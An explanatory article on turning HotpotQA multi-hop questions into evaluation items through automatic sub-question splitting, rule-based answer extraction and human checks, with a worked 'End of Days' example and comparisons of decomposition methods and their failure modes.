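# Building evaluation sets from existing datasets: generated sub-questions, rule-based answer extraction and human checks

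## What is built, and why: one question taken through the three stages

Researchers test language models with evaluation sets, which are collections of questions, each stored with a correct answer (the answer key). A program marks a model by comparing its answers with the keys. Writing such a set by hand is slow. Annotation took more than 300 hours for *Omanic* (2026), a set of 967 questions with every reasoning step written out.

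It is cheaper to build an evaluation set from an existing dataset. A program splits each complicated question into simpler ones, rules or models supply their answers, and people check the results. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer …?*, made 1,000 items this way from HotpotQA, a large reading-comprehension dataset. Their procedure is simple enough to follow through all three stages with a single question.

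A multi-hop question is one that takes two or more facts to answer, usually from different texts. Each step from one fact to the next is a hop. Decomposition means splitting an existing multi-hop question into sub-questions, each of which covers one hop.

### HotpotQA

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) collected the 112,779 questions in *HotpotQA* from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw two paragraphs from Wikipedia and had to write a question that needed both to answer.

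In pilot runs with arbitrary texts, the team found that most pairs of paragraphs don't allow a sensible question of that kind. So they used Wikipedia's links to choose the pairs. They took the first paragraph of every English article and recorded each link from it to another article. If article A links to article B, the subject of B probably has something to do with A, and a question can use that subject to connect the two texts. Their example asks for the birth date of the singer and songwriter of Radiohead. A reader first has to work out that this is Thom Yorke, and can then look up when he was born. Thom Yorke is the bridge entity, meaning the person, place or thing that links the two texts and answers the first sub-question. The team restricted the bridges to hand-picked categories of pages because some articles make poor bridges. For example, a great many articles link to countries,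 and few workers can write a good question about an internet protocol.

About a quarter of the tasks were to write comparison questions instead, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. Tang and colleagues used only the bridge questions.

Workers also marked the sentences that establish the answer, which the dataset stores as "supporting facts". A program then added eight Wikipedia paragraphs to each question as distractors, choosing those that shared the most distinctive words with it. In this version of the task, called the "distractor setting", a model gets the eight distractors and the two original paragraphs, known as the gold paragraphs, in shuffled order. It must answer yes or no, or copy the stretch of text that gives the answer.

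For the development and test sets, Yang and colleagues kept only questions that their own model could not answer with high confidence. Tang and colleagues built their 1,000 items from the development set, so the original questions were all hard for a 2018 model.

### Exact match and F1

The two usual marking rules are exact match and F1, both already in use for *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier dataset of questions about single paragraphs. HotpotQA's marking script, *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, first reduces the model's answer and the key to a plain form: lower case, no punctuation, no "a", "an" or "the". Exact match is 1 if the two strings are then identical and 0 otherwise. F1 measures how many words they share:

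- precision P = shared words ÷ words in the model's answer
- recall R = shared words ÷ words in the key
- F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Suppose the key is "from 1986 to 2013" and the model answers "1986 to 2013", a pair that appears in Tang and colleagues' results. Exact match is 0. The strings share three words, so precision is 3/3 = 1, recall is 3/4 = 0.75, and F1 is 1.5/1.75, or about 0.86. The score for a whole set is the average over its questions, usually written out of 100.

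The answer in that example is right, but exact match scores it 0. F1, in contrast, can give credit to a wrong answer. If the key is "World's Best Goalkeeper" and the model answers "World's Best Defender", two of the three words match, so the answer scores 0.67. Even human answers on SQuAD's test set scored only 77.0 on exact match and 86.8 on F1, mostly because one person had included a phrase that another left out. Tang and colleagues added a third rule, partial match, which accepts an answer if its overlap with the key passes a set threshold.

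### Right answers by a shorter route

All these rules check only the answer, but a model can reach the right answer without taking the steps the question's writer intended. In 2019, three groups showed how often models could do this on HotpotQA.

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that could not combine sentences at all. It scored each sentence against the question separately and picked the best one. For 57.2% of HotpotQA's development questions that sentence contained the answer; a random pick succeeded 5.4% of the time. One of their examples asks in which city a hotel company connected with the Oberoi family has its head office. The intended path runs from the family to the Oberoi Group and from there to Delhi. But the sentence about Delhi also contains the words "hotel company" and "head office", and matching those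 is enough. (Finding the right sentence is easier than giving the answer, so 57.2% is a generous estimate of what such a model could do.)

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, asked their model for full answers. The model, built on Google's language model BERT, read each of the ten paragraphs separately and scored 67.08 F1, while the best published system in their comparison scored 69.76. They explain the result with a question about the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects. Only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, the bonobo, so a model hardly needs the information about the reserve to answer.

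People can do this too. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 bridge questions with one gold paragraph missing, and the students scored 82.06 F1. Another group, given all ten paragraphs, scored 87.37.

Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand and judged that only 27 needed more than one hop. Of the rest, 35 were easy because the distractors were weak, as with the bonobo; 26 contained more conditions than a reader needed; 8 asked for a single fact; and 4 had wrong or ambiguous answers. Yang and colleagues had estimated from a sample of 100 of their own questions that about 6% could be answered from one paragraph.

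Part of that gap comes from what each team counted. Yang and colleagues included comparison questions, which rarely allow a shortcut, and asked whether one of the two gold paragraphs was enough, without considering the distractors. Yet even without the 35 questions that weak distractors made easy, Min and colleagues still found 34 single-hop questions. Careful readers evidently disagree about whether a question "needs" two steps, and someone has to make that judgement again for any set built from HotpotQA.

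*Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) introduced the term "reasoning shortcut" for a way to locate the answer while bypassing the first hop. Jiang and Bansal found one in 26 of 50 bridge questions. They explained that shortcuts arise because workers wrote their questions before anyone had chosen the distractors, so nothing guarantees that both gold paragraphs are necessary once all ten paragraphs are presented together. For example, one question asks what title the IFFHS, a football statistics body, gave Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. Only one paragraph mentions an IFFHS vote in that year, so a reader can find the answer without knowing who the father is.

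To test whether models used such shortcuts, Jiang and Bansal added decoy paragraphs. Each decoy copied the paragraph with the answer but changed the name of its subject and gave a false answer. The true answer was still the only correct one, since the decoy was about a different subject, but word matching now led to both answers. Their baseline model's exact-match score fell from 42.32 to 26.67, then rose to 37.65 after training on decoys. When Min and colleagues swapped in distractors chosen to fool their model, its score also dropped steeply, but it recovered to 60.10 F1 after retraining, so harder distractors help but a model can learn to get around them.

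Those models date from 2019. Today's models were trained on most of Wikipedia, so they may be able to answer without using the paragraphs at all. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LastingBench*, gave models HotpotQA questions without the paragraphs. GPT-4o got 41% exactly right and DeepSeek-V3 got 39%. Fang and colleagues interpret this as leakage of the dataset into training. Some of it could also be ordinary knowledge, since a model may know when Thom Yorke was born without having seen the test question. In either case, a right answer is not evidence that the model read the texts and combined their information. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning inside language models, concludes that they frequently skip the intermediate step by associating the question directly with the answer.

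HotpotQA is still used. *GRASP* (Jenkins, Korlakai Vinayak and Hu, 2026) compared search systems on it, and the best scored 67.8% on exact match and 80.7 on F1.

The 2019 studies tested for shortcuts by removing paragraphs from the model's input or adding new ones. Tang and colleagues kept the paragraphs unchanged and asked the model directly about the intermediate reasoning steps. For example, a system that reached its answer by first identifying a film should be able to name that film.

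### "End of Days" from start to finish

The multi-hop question is in what year Guns N' Roses did a promo for a movie with Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. The movie is *End of Days*, and the reference answer is 1999.

One gold paragraph describes *End of Days*, a 1999 film in which Schwarzenegger plays Jericho Cane, a former New York Police Department detective. The other is about "Oh My God", a Guns N' Roses song released in 1999 on the film's soundtrack. One of the eight distractors is about *True Lies*, a 1994 action film that also stars Schwarzenegger.

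**Splitting.** A model trained on 400 hand-split questions predicts where to cut a question. Here it cuts before and after the words "a movie". This leaves "What year did Guns N Roses perform a promo for" on the left and "starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York Police detective" on the right. Handwritten rules turn the pieces into two raw sub-questions. The first is "Which movie starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York Police detective?", which is ungrammatical. The second is the left-hand piece with a blank at the end for the movie's name.

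**Finding the answers.** The program finds the name of that movie by matching text. The HotpotQA worker had to use both paragraphs, so the bridge entity between them is very likely the answer to the first sub-question. The program looks for the title of one paragraph in the text of the other, finds "End of Days" in the paragraph about the song, stores it as the first sub-answer and writes it into the blank. For the second sub-answer, it copies the answer to the original question, 1999.

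The program therefore uses one guess in both the first sub-answer and the second sub-question. If it had picked the wrong title, both would contain the same error. There would be more to correct, but a reviewer would also have two chances to notice the mistake.

In the human check, the reviewer sees the original question and its key, both sub-questions with their answers, and the two gold paragraphs. The reviewer first discards questions that don't need two hops or whose HotpotQA key is wrong, then corrects any faults in the rest. In this item, the reviewer changed "starring" to "stars".

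The finished record looks like this:

| Field | Content | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Two gold paragraphs and eight distractors | HotpotQA |
| Question | What year did Guns N Roses perform a promo for a movie …? | HotpotQA |
| Answer | 1999 | HotpotQA |
| Sub-question 1 | Which movie stars Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York Police detective? | Splitting, then the reviewer's correction |
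| Sub-answer 1 | End of Days | Finding the answers |
| Sub-question 2 | What year did Guns N Roses perform a promo for End of Days? | Splitting; the answer stage filled the blank |
| Sub-answer 2 | 1999 | Finding the answers (a copy of the original key) |

Tang and colleagues released the set as three files, one each for the first sub-questions, the second sub-questions and the original questions.

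The item is usable, but it has two weaknesses that come from its source rather than from the splitting or the answer rule. The HotpotQA worker wrote "perform a promo", which is a rather loose way to describe putting a song on a soundtrack. Both gold paragraphs also contain 1999, one as the year of the film and the other as the year of the song, so a system that finds *End of Days* and reports its release date gets full marks on the second sub-question without reading about Guns N' Roses. A reviewer who compares the item with its paragraphs will still find every answer correct.

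The item still reveals an error that the original question could not. One system in the experiment answered 1999 to both the whole question and the second sub-question, but when asked for the movie, it wrongly answered *True Lies*. It probably found the date by matching the band's name to the words near the year, as Tang and colleagues suggest. HotpotQA's own marking counts the answer to the whole question as correct. The three systems tested each missed at least one sub-question in between 49.8% and 60.4% of the multi-hop questions they got exactly right.

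A figure like that is only as good as the items behind it, and each stage can spoil an item in its own way:

| Stage | What it takes in | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | The multi-hop question | A cut in the wrong place loses a condition or attaches it to the wrong sub-question; the rules leave broken grammar |
| Finding the answers | The gold paragraphs and their titles, the original question and its key | The program picks the wrong title, or finds none; a wrong HotpotQA key becomes a wrong second sub-answer |
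| Human check | The question, the sub-questions, all the answers and the two gold paragraphs | The reviewer overlooks a fault, or has no way to see it: a shortcut that depends on weak distractors doesn't show in the gold paragraphs |

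## Splitting a question into sub-questions

Researchers developed most question-splitting methods to help systems answer hard questions. Such a system splits a question, answers the parts and combines the answers, and its designers consider a split good if the final answer is right. In an evaluation set, a program marks each sub-question separately, so each one must also make sense without the original question and have a single right answer.

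There are four main ways to split a question. A program can copy pieces of the question and patch them with rules, as Tang and colleagues did. This needs few training examples and cannot invent content. A model can learn to rewrite hard questions from a large stock of simple ones, which needs no hand-split examples and produces more fluent wording. People can restate the question as a numbered list of steps in a restricted language, which also covers counting, sorting and arithmetic. The usual choice in 2025 and 2026 is to prompt a language model, which needs no training and can also use the paragraphs.

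### Copying pieces of the question

Tang and colleagues took their splitter from DecompRC, a question-answering system that Min, Zhong and colleagues built for HotpotQA (*Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring*, 2019). DecompRC is based on the idea that a sub-question is usually a stretch of the original question with light edits. A model can learn from a few hundred examples to point at two or three words, whereas learning to write a question word by word takes a lot of training data.

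They distinguish three types of multi-hop question: comparison, bridging and intersection. Bridging questions require one fact before the reader can look for the next, and intersection questions ask for something that meets two independent conditions. Among 184 multi-hop questions from the development set, 47% were bridging, 23% intersection, 22% comparison and 8% none of these. HotpotQA has only two labels, "bridge" and "comparison", so intersection questions carry the "bridge" label. If the sample is typical, about three in ten of the multi-hop questions labelled "bridge" are intersection questions. Tang and colleagues drew their items from the questions with that label.

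The splitter reads only the question. BERT turns each of the n words into a vector of 768 numbers. The splitter multiplies these vectors, stacked in a matrix U, by a trained matrix W that has one column for each split point:

Y = softmax(UW)

The softmax makes each column of Y add up to 1, so that Y[i, j] is the probability that word i is split point j. A bridging question has three split points: the start of the piece to copy, its head word (the noun for the kind of thing wanted) and its end. The program picks the positions i₁ ≤ i₂ ≤ i₃ with the highest product

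Y[i₁, 1] × Y[i₂, 2] × Y[i₃, 3]

For the question "Which team does the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP play for?", a model might give "the" a probability of 0.9 as the start, and give "team" 0.5 and "player" 0.45 as the head word (invented numbers). "Team" has the higher probability, but it comes before "the", and the head word can't come before the start. "Team" could only be chosen with an earlier start. If no earlier start has a probability above 0.05, that pair scores at most 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, while "the" and "player" score 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405 and are chosen. The end falls after "MVP".

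The rest is string editing:

1. Copy the piece from start to end: "the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP".
2. Find an article in the five words before the head word and replace it with "which". The result is the first sub-question, "Which player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP?"
3. Put a blank where the piece stood. The result is the second sub-question, "Which team does ___ play for?"

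One paragraph names Buddy Hield as the tournament's MVP and another says he plays for the Sacramento Kings, so both sub-questions have answers. But the first sub-question lacks a verb because the rule only replaces the article. The same rule caused the error the reviewer had to correct in the *End of Days* item.

For an intersection question, the model picks two points that cut the question into three pieces. If the middle piece starts with a question word, that piece goes into both sub-questions. "Stories USA starred / which actor and comedian / from 'The Office'?" becomes "Stories USA starred which actor and comedian?" and "Which actor and comedian from 'The Office'?" Otherwise, the first piece goes into both. "Which actor / born in Ohio / starred in Stories USA?" would give "Which actor born in Ohio?" and "Which actor starred in Stories USA?" Neither kind of sub-question is much use in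 a test by itself, because it can have many correct answers, as "Which actor born in Ohio?" does.

Splitting a comparison question requires four positions in its text, the start and end of each name. A list of keywords then determines which of ten operations to use. For example, "Who was born earlier, Emma Bull or Virginia Woolf?" becomes "Emma Bull was born when?", "Virginia Woolf was born when?" and an instruction to pick the smaller value. The word "older" also selects the smaller value, which is right for birth dates but would be wrong for ages.

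The 400 training annotations cover 200 bridging and 200 intersection questions. For each, an annotator chose the type, clicked on two or three words and immediately saw the sub-questions that the rules made from those clicks. Annotators received one-on-one tutorials and could refer to 100 worked examples. They skipped ambiguous questions, so the model learned only from clear cases. Comparison questions needed no clicks, because a program found the two names by matching the question against the supporting facts.

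To guard against splitting a question the wrong way, DecompRC splits it in every way it can, answers each version, and then uses a separate model to choose among them based on the answers and the evidence. The system scored 70.57 F1 on the development set with this step, and 63.59 when it chose the type from the question alone. A perfect choice every time would have given 76.75. Tang and colleagues describe using the split points and the rewriting rules but don't mention a model for choosing among the splits, so a question split as the wrong type presumably went straight to the reviewer.

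### A test on 50 questions

To test the quality of the copied sub-questions, Min and colleagues replaced them with better ones for 50 bridging questions and left the rest of the system unchanged.

| Source of the sub-questions | F1 |
|---|---|
| Copied, split points predicted after 200 training examples | 65.44 |
| Copied, split points predicted after 400 training examples | 69.44 |
| Copied, split points marked by people | 70.41 |
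| Written freely by people | 70.76 |

A copied sub-question might read "Robert Smith founded which multinational company?" where a person wrote "Which multinational company was founded by Robert Smith?" Min and colleagues conclude that copied sub-questions are as effective as freely written ones. DecompRC uses the version with 200 examples, so Tang and colleagues most likely used the splitter in the first row.

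With 50 questions, each question is worth 2 points. The first two rows differ by exactly 4.00 points, which is what two questions changing from wrong to right would produce. The second and last rows differ by less than one question. Each score alone has a margin of error of up to 13 points either way. Comparisons between rows are somewhat more precise because all four rows use the same questions. But even if every change went in the same direction, at least six questions, or 12 points, would have to change for the difference to be significant on a standard sign test.

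The test rules out a severe failure, because the score would have fallen sharply if predicted splits had ruined a third of the questions. It can't show that the four kinds of sub-question are equally good, or even that 400 examples are better than 200.

The score also measures how well one particular model copes with clumsy sub-questions, and a larger sample would not fix that. Min and colleagues trained their reading model on questions with words removed at random and question words replaced by "the", so that it would tolerate such sub-questions. Other models have not had this training. If one of them fails on "Which player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP?", the tester can't tell whether the cause was a missing fact or the bad grammar.

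### When people answer the sub-questions

Min and colleagues then had people answer the sub-questions instead of the reading model, again for 50 bridging questions. The participants didn't see the original question. They had to answer each sub-question without combining paragraphs, or mark it as a failure if they couldn't. They scored 72.67 F1, only about two points more than the model had scored with hand-marked splits.

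There were 15 failures:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer key in HotpotQA | 1 |
| Answer matched the key only in part | 3 |
| Mistake by the person answering | 3 |
| Confusing question | 1 |
| A sub-question still needed two paragraphs | 2 |
| The sub-questions had lost some information | 2 |
| The first sub-question had several right answers | 3 |

The last three rows are faults of decomposition, seven in all, or 14% of the 50 questions. (With a sample this small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 26%.)

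People made these splits by hand, without the pointer, so a badly trained model can't have caused the seven faults. The faults remain even when a careful person chooses the best places to cut, and a program adds its own mistakes to them.

The most instructive of the seven asks which animal races each year for a national title as part of a post-season college football game. The first sub-question is "Which post-season NCAA Division I Football Bowl Subdivision college football game?", and the paragraphs mention several. Only one of them features an animal race, but that condition is in the other half of the question. To repair the item, a reviewer would have to move the race into the first sub-question, which would then cover nearly everything in the original. Min and colleagues suggest giving the answering system the original question along with the sub-questions. That works for a system,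 but in a test the model could answer the whole question and work backwards, which would defeat the purpose of splitting it.

### Steps that the question doesn't mention

Some questions can't be split by dividing their text, because they take two facts to answer but their wording mentions only one step. Min and colleagues give the example "What country is the Selun located in?" According to one paragraph, the Selun, a mountain, is in the canton of St. Gallen, and according to another, St. Gallen is a canton of Switzerland.

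A program that must split every question will do so even when the question doesn't mention the step needed to answer it. *Locate Then Ask* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which DecompRC splits a question about the city where Marine Air Control Group 28 is located. The first sub-question, "Which Marine Air Control Group 28?", just copies the unit's name and swaps the article. The second asks for the city of Marine Tactical Air Command Squadron 28, a name from one of the paragraphs. Neither asks for the unit's base, an air station called Cherry Point. A better split would ask first for the base and then for its city, but no splitter could find that in the question, which never mentions a base.

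Wang and colleagues therefore reverse the order. Their system first finds the sentence that supports the current step, then writes a question about it, guided by the words that sentence shares with the original question. *GenDec* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also uses the evidence to split questions, but for a different reason. If the second sub-question has a blank for the first answer, a wrong first answer makes the second sub-question wrong too. Their model avoids this by writing the name in directly, as in "How many tournaments did Roberto De Vicenzo win?" Sub-questions in a test need to be complete like this anyway, and Tang and colleagues completed theirs by filling in the blank afterwards.

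A sub-question written from the supporting sentence tends to share words with it, so a model may be able to answer by matching words, which is the shortcut that sub-questions are supposed to expose. The splitter can also pick the wrong sentence and put a wrong name into a fluent question, which is harder to spot than a garbled question.

### Rewriting without examples

Perez, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering*, wanted to avoid hand-split examples altogether. Their model ONUS starts from rough guesses. For each HotpotQA question q, a program searches about ten million simple questions, most of them from the web, for the pair s₁, s₂ with the highest value of

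sim(q, s₁) + sim(q, s₂) − sim(s₁, s₂)

where sim measures how similar two questions are, from the vectors of their words. The first two terms favour simple questions that resemble the hard one, and the third penalises a pair that says the same thing twice.

The pairs of simple questions match the hard questions poorly, since a question from the web is often about a different person. ONUS therefore ignores which pair belongs to which hard question and learns from the hard questions and the pairs as two separate collections. It turns a hard question into a pair of simple ones and then reconstructs the original from them, and it does the same in the other direction. Translation researchers call this back-translation and use it for languages without parallel texts. The model is also trained to restore questions with missing or shuffled words.

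ONUS's sub-questions were better worded than DecompRC's, with a classifier labelling 60.9% of them well formed, against 32.6%. For a question about whether Coldplay and Pierre Bouvier come from the same country, DecompRC produced "Is Coldplay from which country?" and ONUS produced "Where are Coldplay and Coldplay from?", which is more fluent but still wrong because it names Coldplay twice and omits Bouvier.

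Sub-questions from ONUS and DecompRC helped the final model about equally: it scored 80.1 F1 with ONUS's and 79.8 with DecompRC's, against 77.0 with none. These scores are poor evidence of the sub-questions' quality, because the model needed only the sentences retrieved as answers. When Perez and colleagues gave it the sub-questions without the answers, it scored 76.9, and when they gave it the answers without the sub-questions, it scored 80.2. A bad sub-question can still retrieve a useful sentence. For example, "How many copies of Roald Dahl's?" retrieved a sentence about his sales, though the question is too badly formed to use in a test.

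ONUS always writes two sub-questions, and in its published examples neither has a blank for the other's answer. Using it to build a test set therefore saves 400 simple annotations but gives the reviewer more work.

### A list of steps: QDMR and Break

Wolfson, Geva and colleagues (2020), in *Break It Down*, took the opposite approach and tightened the format. Their Question Decomposition Meaning Representation, or QDMR, writes a question as a sequence of steps. Each step performs one of 13 operations and may refer to the result of an earlier step by its number, and the last step returns the answer. "Select" fetches a set of things, "filter" keeps those that meet a condition, and "project" goes from a thing to something related to it. The other ten cover totals, grouping, superlatives, comparison with a number, union, intersection, exclusion, sorting, yes/no tests and arithmetic. In this notation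 the Guns N' Roses question would read:

1. Return movies
2. Return #1 starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York Police detective
3. Return the year that Guns N Roses performed a promo for #2

A coarser, "high-level" form would merge the first two steps here, giving the same two parts as DecompRC. Wolfson and colleagues introduced it for reading-comprehension questions because a long phrase in such a question often matches a long phrase in the text, and each extra step can introduce another error. A program can also change one step to produce a variant of the question.

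The Break dataset contains 83,978 of these decompositions for questions from ten datasets, including 10,575 from HotpotQA in the high-level form. Sixty-four crowd workers wrote them, after passing a trial in which they had to split at least eight of ten questions correctly. They could use only the question's words and their inflections, 66 function words, and references to earlier steps. Experts reviewed more than 9,000 decompositions during collection and kept only workers who were right at least 90% of the time.

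Each decomposition cost $0.40, so people could split the questions for a 1,000-item set for $400, and automating the work saves little at this scale. Break contains decompositions of 2,765 questions from HotpotQA's development set. These aren't ready to use as a test, because the steps are commands that someone has to turn into questions and, as *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* (2022) notes, Break has no reference answers for the intermediate steps.

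Wolfson and colleagues' experts judged 97.4% of 500 sampled decompositions correct, whereas 14% of Min and colleagues' hand-made splits were faulty. The rates probably differ because the judges had different tasks. Wolfson and colleagues' experts compared the steps with the question, and by that standard "Return the post-season college football game" is a good first step. Min and colleagues' participants had to find the answer in the paragraphs, where there were several games. People who check decompositions without reading the paragraphs will miss this kind of fault, however careful they are.

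Automatic splitting did much worse. Of 100 decompositions from the best trained model, 54 were right, meaning identical or equivalent to the human version. In one failure, on a question about a *MASH* star with a cameo in the film *Dayton's Devils*, the model wrote a first step that returns "the MASH" instead of the star. A baseline of 12 handwritten grammar rules almost never reproduced the human steps exactly.

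These differences also affected the answers. Wolfson and colleagues ran one question-answering system on the 2,765 HotpotQA questions with three sets of steps, and the system had to find the paragraphs in Wikipedia on its own. It scored 26.5 F1 with the handwritten rules, 37.7 with the trained model's steps and 44.6 with the human ones. The quality of the split clearly matters in this test, which used thousands of questions instead of 50 and gave the system no original question to fall back on.

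Researchers still use Break's human splits. Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, used two-step decompositions from Break to test twelve language models on HotpotQA and on DROP, a dataset of questions that involve counting and arithmetic. They asked each model the whole question, then the two steps in turn, and checked whether the answers agreed. On each of the four datasets they used, models whose answers agreed more often were also more accurate, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.94. Checking agreement doesn't require answer keys, so the answers missing from Break didn't matter.

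### Prompting a language model

By 2025, prompting had largely replaced trained question splitters. The model may write all the sub-questions at once or one at a time. In *MultiCube-RAG for Multi-hop Question Answering* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the model writes one sub-question, looks up the answer, and uses that answer in the next. A live system that does this can carry a wrong answer into later sub-questions. Test builders who have reference answers can avoid this problem. *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (2025) inserts the reference answer from each step into the next sub-question, whatever the tested model answered.

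People who check a prompted model's sub-questions tend to approve of them. *Rethinking Decomposition* (Liao, Gill and colleagues, 2026) reports that people assessed 258 sub-questions that a model had written for 82 questions put to databases, and found them generally valid. The assessors judged whether each sub-question was valid and relevant to the original, but a set of valid sub-questions can still be unfit for a test because it leaves out a step or puts the steps in the wrong order. One bad sub-question also spoils a whole item, so the share of spoiled items is usually higher than the share of bad sub-questions. Stronger models should make fewer of these mistakes, but they can't remove an ambiguity in the source question.

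Prompted models also vary in how many sub-questions they write. *From Query to Logic* (2025) compared the number of sub-questions with the number of facts each question required, as recorded in the dataset. The numbers matched in 46.4% of cases. The model wrote one sub-question too many in 39.2% and one too few in 12.4%. F1 was highest with one too many (0.686, against 0.479 for a match and 0.408 for one too few), so the designer of an answering system has little reason to discourage extra sub-questions.

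The number of sub-questions affects the sub-question failure rate, which counts a multi-hop question as a failure if the model misses any of its sub-questions. Suppose a model gets each sub-question right 90% of the time, independently. It then misses at least one in 19% of questions with two sub-questions, and in 27% of questions with three. The model would look worse only because the splitter produced more sub-questions. The simplest remedy is to fix the number of steps in the prompt, but that forces a split on questions that need only one. When the model in *Knowledge Graph-extended Retrieval Augmented Generation for Question Answering* (2025) chose the number of steps itself, it still added steps to about 16% of one-hop questions, usually ambiguous ones. Unnecessary splits would come up often with HotpotQA, because many of its questions can be answered in one hop.

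Reports that splitting is now a minor source of error are based on final answers, so they may miss bad sub-questions. *PRISM* (2025) examined 100 wrong answers on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, a dataset of questions with two to four hops, and traced only 8% to the split. *Hi-Q* (2026) generated several alternative splits for each question and chose the answer by vote among them. Accuracy rose slightly while the cost grew almost in proportion to the number of splits, and the paper concludes that early splitting errors rarely carry through to the final answer. However, a strong model can recover from a bad sub-question and still answer the whole question correctly, in which case the bad sub-question isn't counted as an error. If that sub-question is part of an evaluation set, models are still scored on it.

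A second model can catch some of these faults before a person reviews the split. *ComposeRAG* (2025) prompts a model to assume the split may be wrong and to look for missing information, bad ordering and steps that depend on uncertain answers. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) uses splitting itself as a check. One model joins single facts into a question, and another splits the question again. The question is discarded if the split skips a step or adds something new. A third model rejects questions with more than one right answer.

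When people have already recorded the steps for answering a question, it is safer to keep those steps and have the model only word the sub-questions. MuSiQue includes these steps, partly in shorthand. *IterCOMP* (2026) used GPT-4o to write sub-questions and answers from them for 1,200 questions. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Mo, Mo and Zhu, 2026) turned the shorthand into ordinary questions before asking a model whether a set of passages answered each one. Break could supply the steps for HotpotQA.

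### How to recognise a bad split

The same few errors turn up with all four methods, and each leaves a different trace in the output:

- A lost constraint. A rewriting model may drop a condition entirely, and then a word from the original question appears in neither sub-question, which a program can check. Copying keeps nearly every word, so there the condition ends up in the wrong sub-question. The sign is a sub-question that is too broad next to one that is oddly specific.
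- Several valid answers. This is the hardest error to see, because the sub-question usually reads well and its stored answer is correct. It shows only when someone searches the paragraphs for a second answer. If the rival answer is in a distractor, a reviewer who sees only the two gold paragraphs will miss it.
- An implicit step. The first sub-question asks for something it already names, as in "Which Marine Air Control Group 28?", or the second is just the original question again. The object that connects the two paragraphs appears in neither.
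- The wrong question type. If the program treats the *Stories USA* question as bridging, the first sub-question asks for an actor from "The Office" and the second becomes "Stories USA starred ___?" Once the program fills the blank, the second sub-question contains its own answer. In a QDMR list the error can be subtler. One crowd worker, asked for private institutions founded after 1990, combined the two conditions with "or", so every step looked fine and the result included institutions that met only one of them.
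- A needless step. There are more sub-questions than facts to find, and the answer to one of them already stands in the original question.

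## Finding the answers to the sub-questions

Once a program has split a question, each sub-question needs an answer key. There are four ways to get one without having someone write it:

- Inherit the original answer. The last sub-question usually asks for the same thing as the whole question, so the program can copy the key.
- Read the answer off the dataset's structure. Each HotpotQA bridge question rests on a link between two Wikipedia articles, and the title of the linked article is often the first sub-answer.
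- Compute it from a known answer. If the key to "Which singer is younger, Shirley Manson or Jim Kerr?" is Shirley Manson, the key to the same question with "older" is Jim Kerr.
- Let a question-answering model answer each step.

Tang and colleagues copied the second sub-answer from the source dataset and took the first from the titles. Both methods need very little compute because they don't use a model. But a copied answer repeats any mistake in the source, and a title may not be the intermediate answer the question's writer had in mind.

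### Three rules for the bridge entity

The program compares the titles and texts of the two gold paragraphs, A and B. It applies one of three rules, depending on whether each title appears in the other paragraph:

1. Only one title appears in the other paragraph. If A's title is in B's text and B's title isn't in A's, then A's title is the bridge entity. The paragraph about the song "Oh My God" mentions *End of Days*, so the program picks *End of Days*.
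2. Neither title appears in the other paragraph. Wikipedia sometimes refers to a thing by a name other than its article's title, so the program picks the title that has more text in common with the other paragraph. One HotpotQA question combines the article "African buffalo" with one about the Mwabvi Wildlife Reserve, where "buffalo" bathe in a river. If neither paragraph contains the other's full title, the word "buffalo" should tip the choice to "African buffalo".
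3. Both titles appear in the other paragraph. The program picks the title that is in neither the question nor the original answer. Wikipedia's articles on Radiohead and Thom Yorke name each other. The question about when Radiohead's singer was born mentions the band, which leaves Thom Yorke.

Tang and colleagues' reason for the last rule fits only a title missing from both the question and the final answer, because they explain that an entity is unlikely to be the bridge if it appears in either. Their wording of the rule could also cover a title missing from only one of them.

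If neither title qualifies, or both do, the program leaves the bridge entity unidentified. This could have happened with *End of Days*. Neither that title nor "Oh My God" appears in the question or the answer, so both would have passed the third rule if the film's paragraph had also named the song. Tang and colleagues don't report how many questions had no bridge entity identified, or whether the reviewer supplied the missing ones.

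A key taken from a title also keeps Wikipedia's title format. One key in the finished set is "City of Angles (film)", which looks like an article title, and a model that answered "City of Angles" scored 0 on exact match. A program can easily remove the bracketed word, and evidently did so for *End of Days*.

### Where the rules break

Yang and colleagues introduce HotpotQA with a question that these rules get wrong. It asks for the earlier band of a musician in Mother Love Bone who died shortly before their album "Apple" came out. The musician is Andrew Wood, and the answer is Malfunkshun. One gold paragraph is about Mother Love Bone and the other is about *Return to Olympus*, Malfunkshun's only album. The program picks Mother Love Bone instead of Andrew Wood because the album's paragraph names Mother Love Bone, but Mother Love Bone's paragraph doesn't name the album. Both paragraphs mention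 Wood, but the program can only return a paragraph's title, and his name is not the title of either.

The second sub-question then becomes "What was the former band of Mother Love Bone?", with the inherited key Malfunkshun. This looks reasonable to a hurried reader because both bands are real and shared a singer. But "Mother Love Bone" can't be the answer to the first sub-question, which already contains those words, and a simple test would catch the mistake. Tang and colleagues' program checks whether the title is in the question only when both titles appear in the other paragraph. If it always checked, it would find no bridge entity for this question instead of a wrong one.

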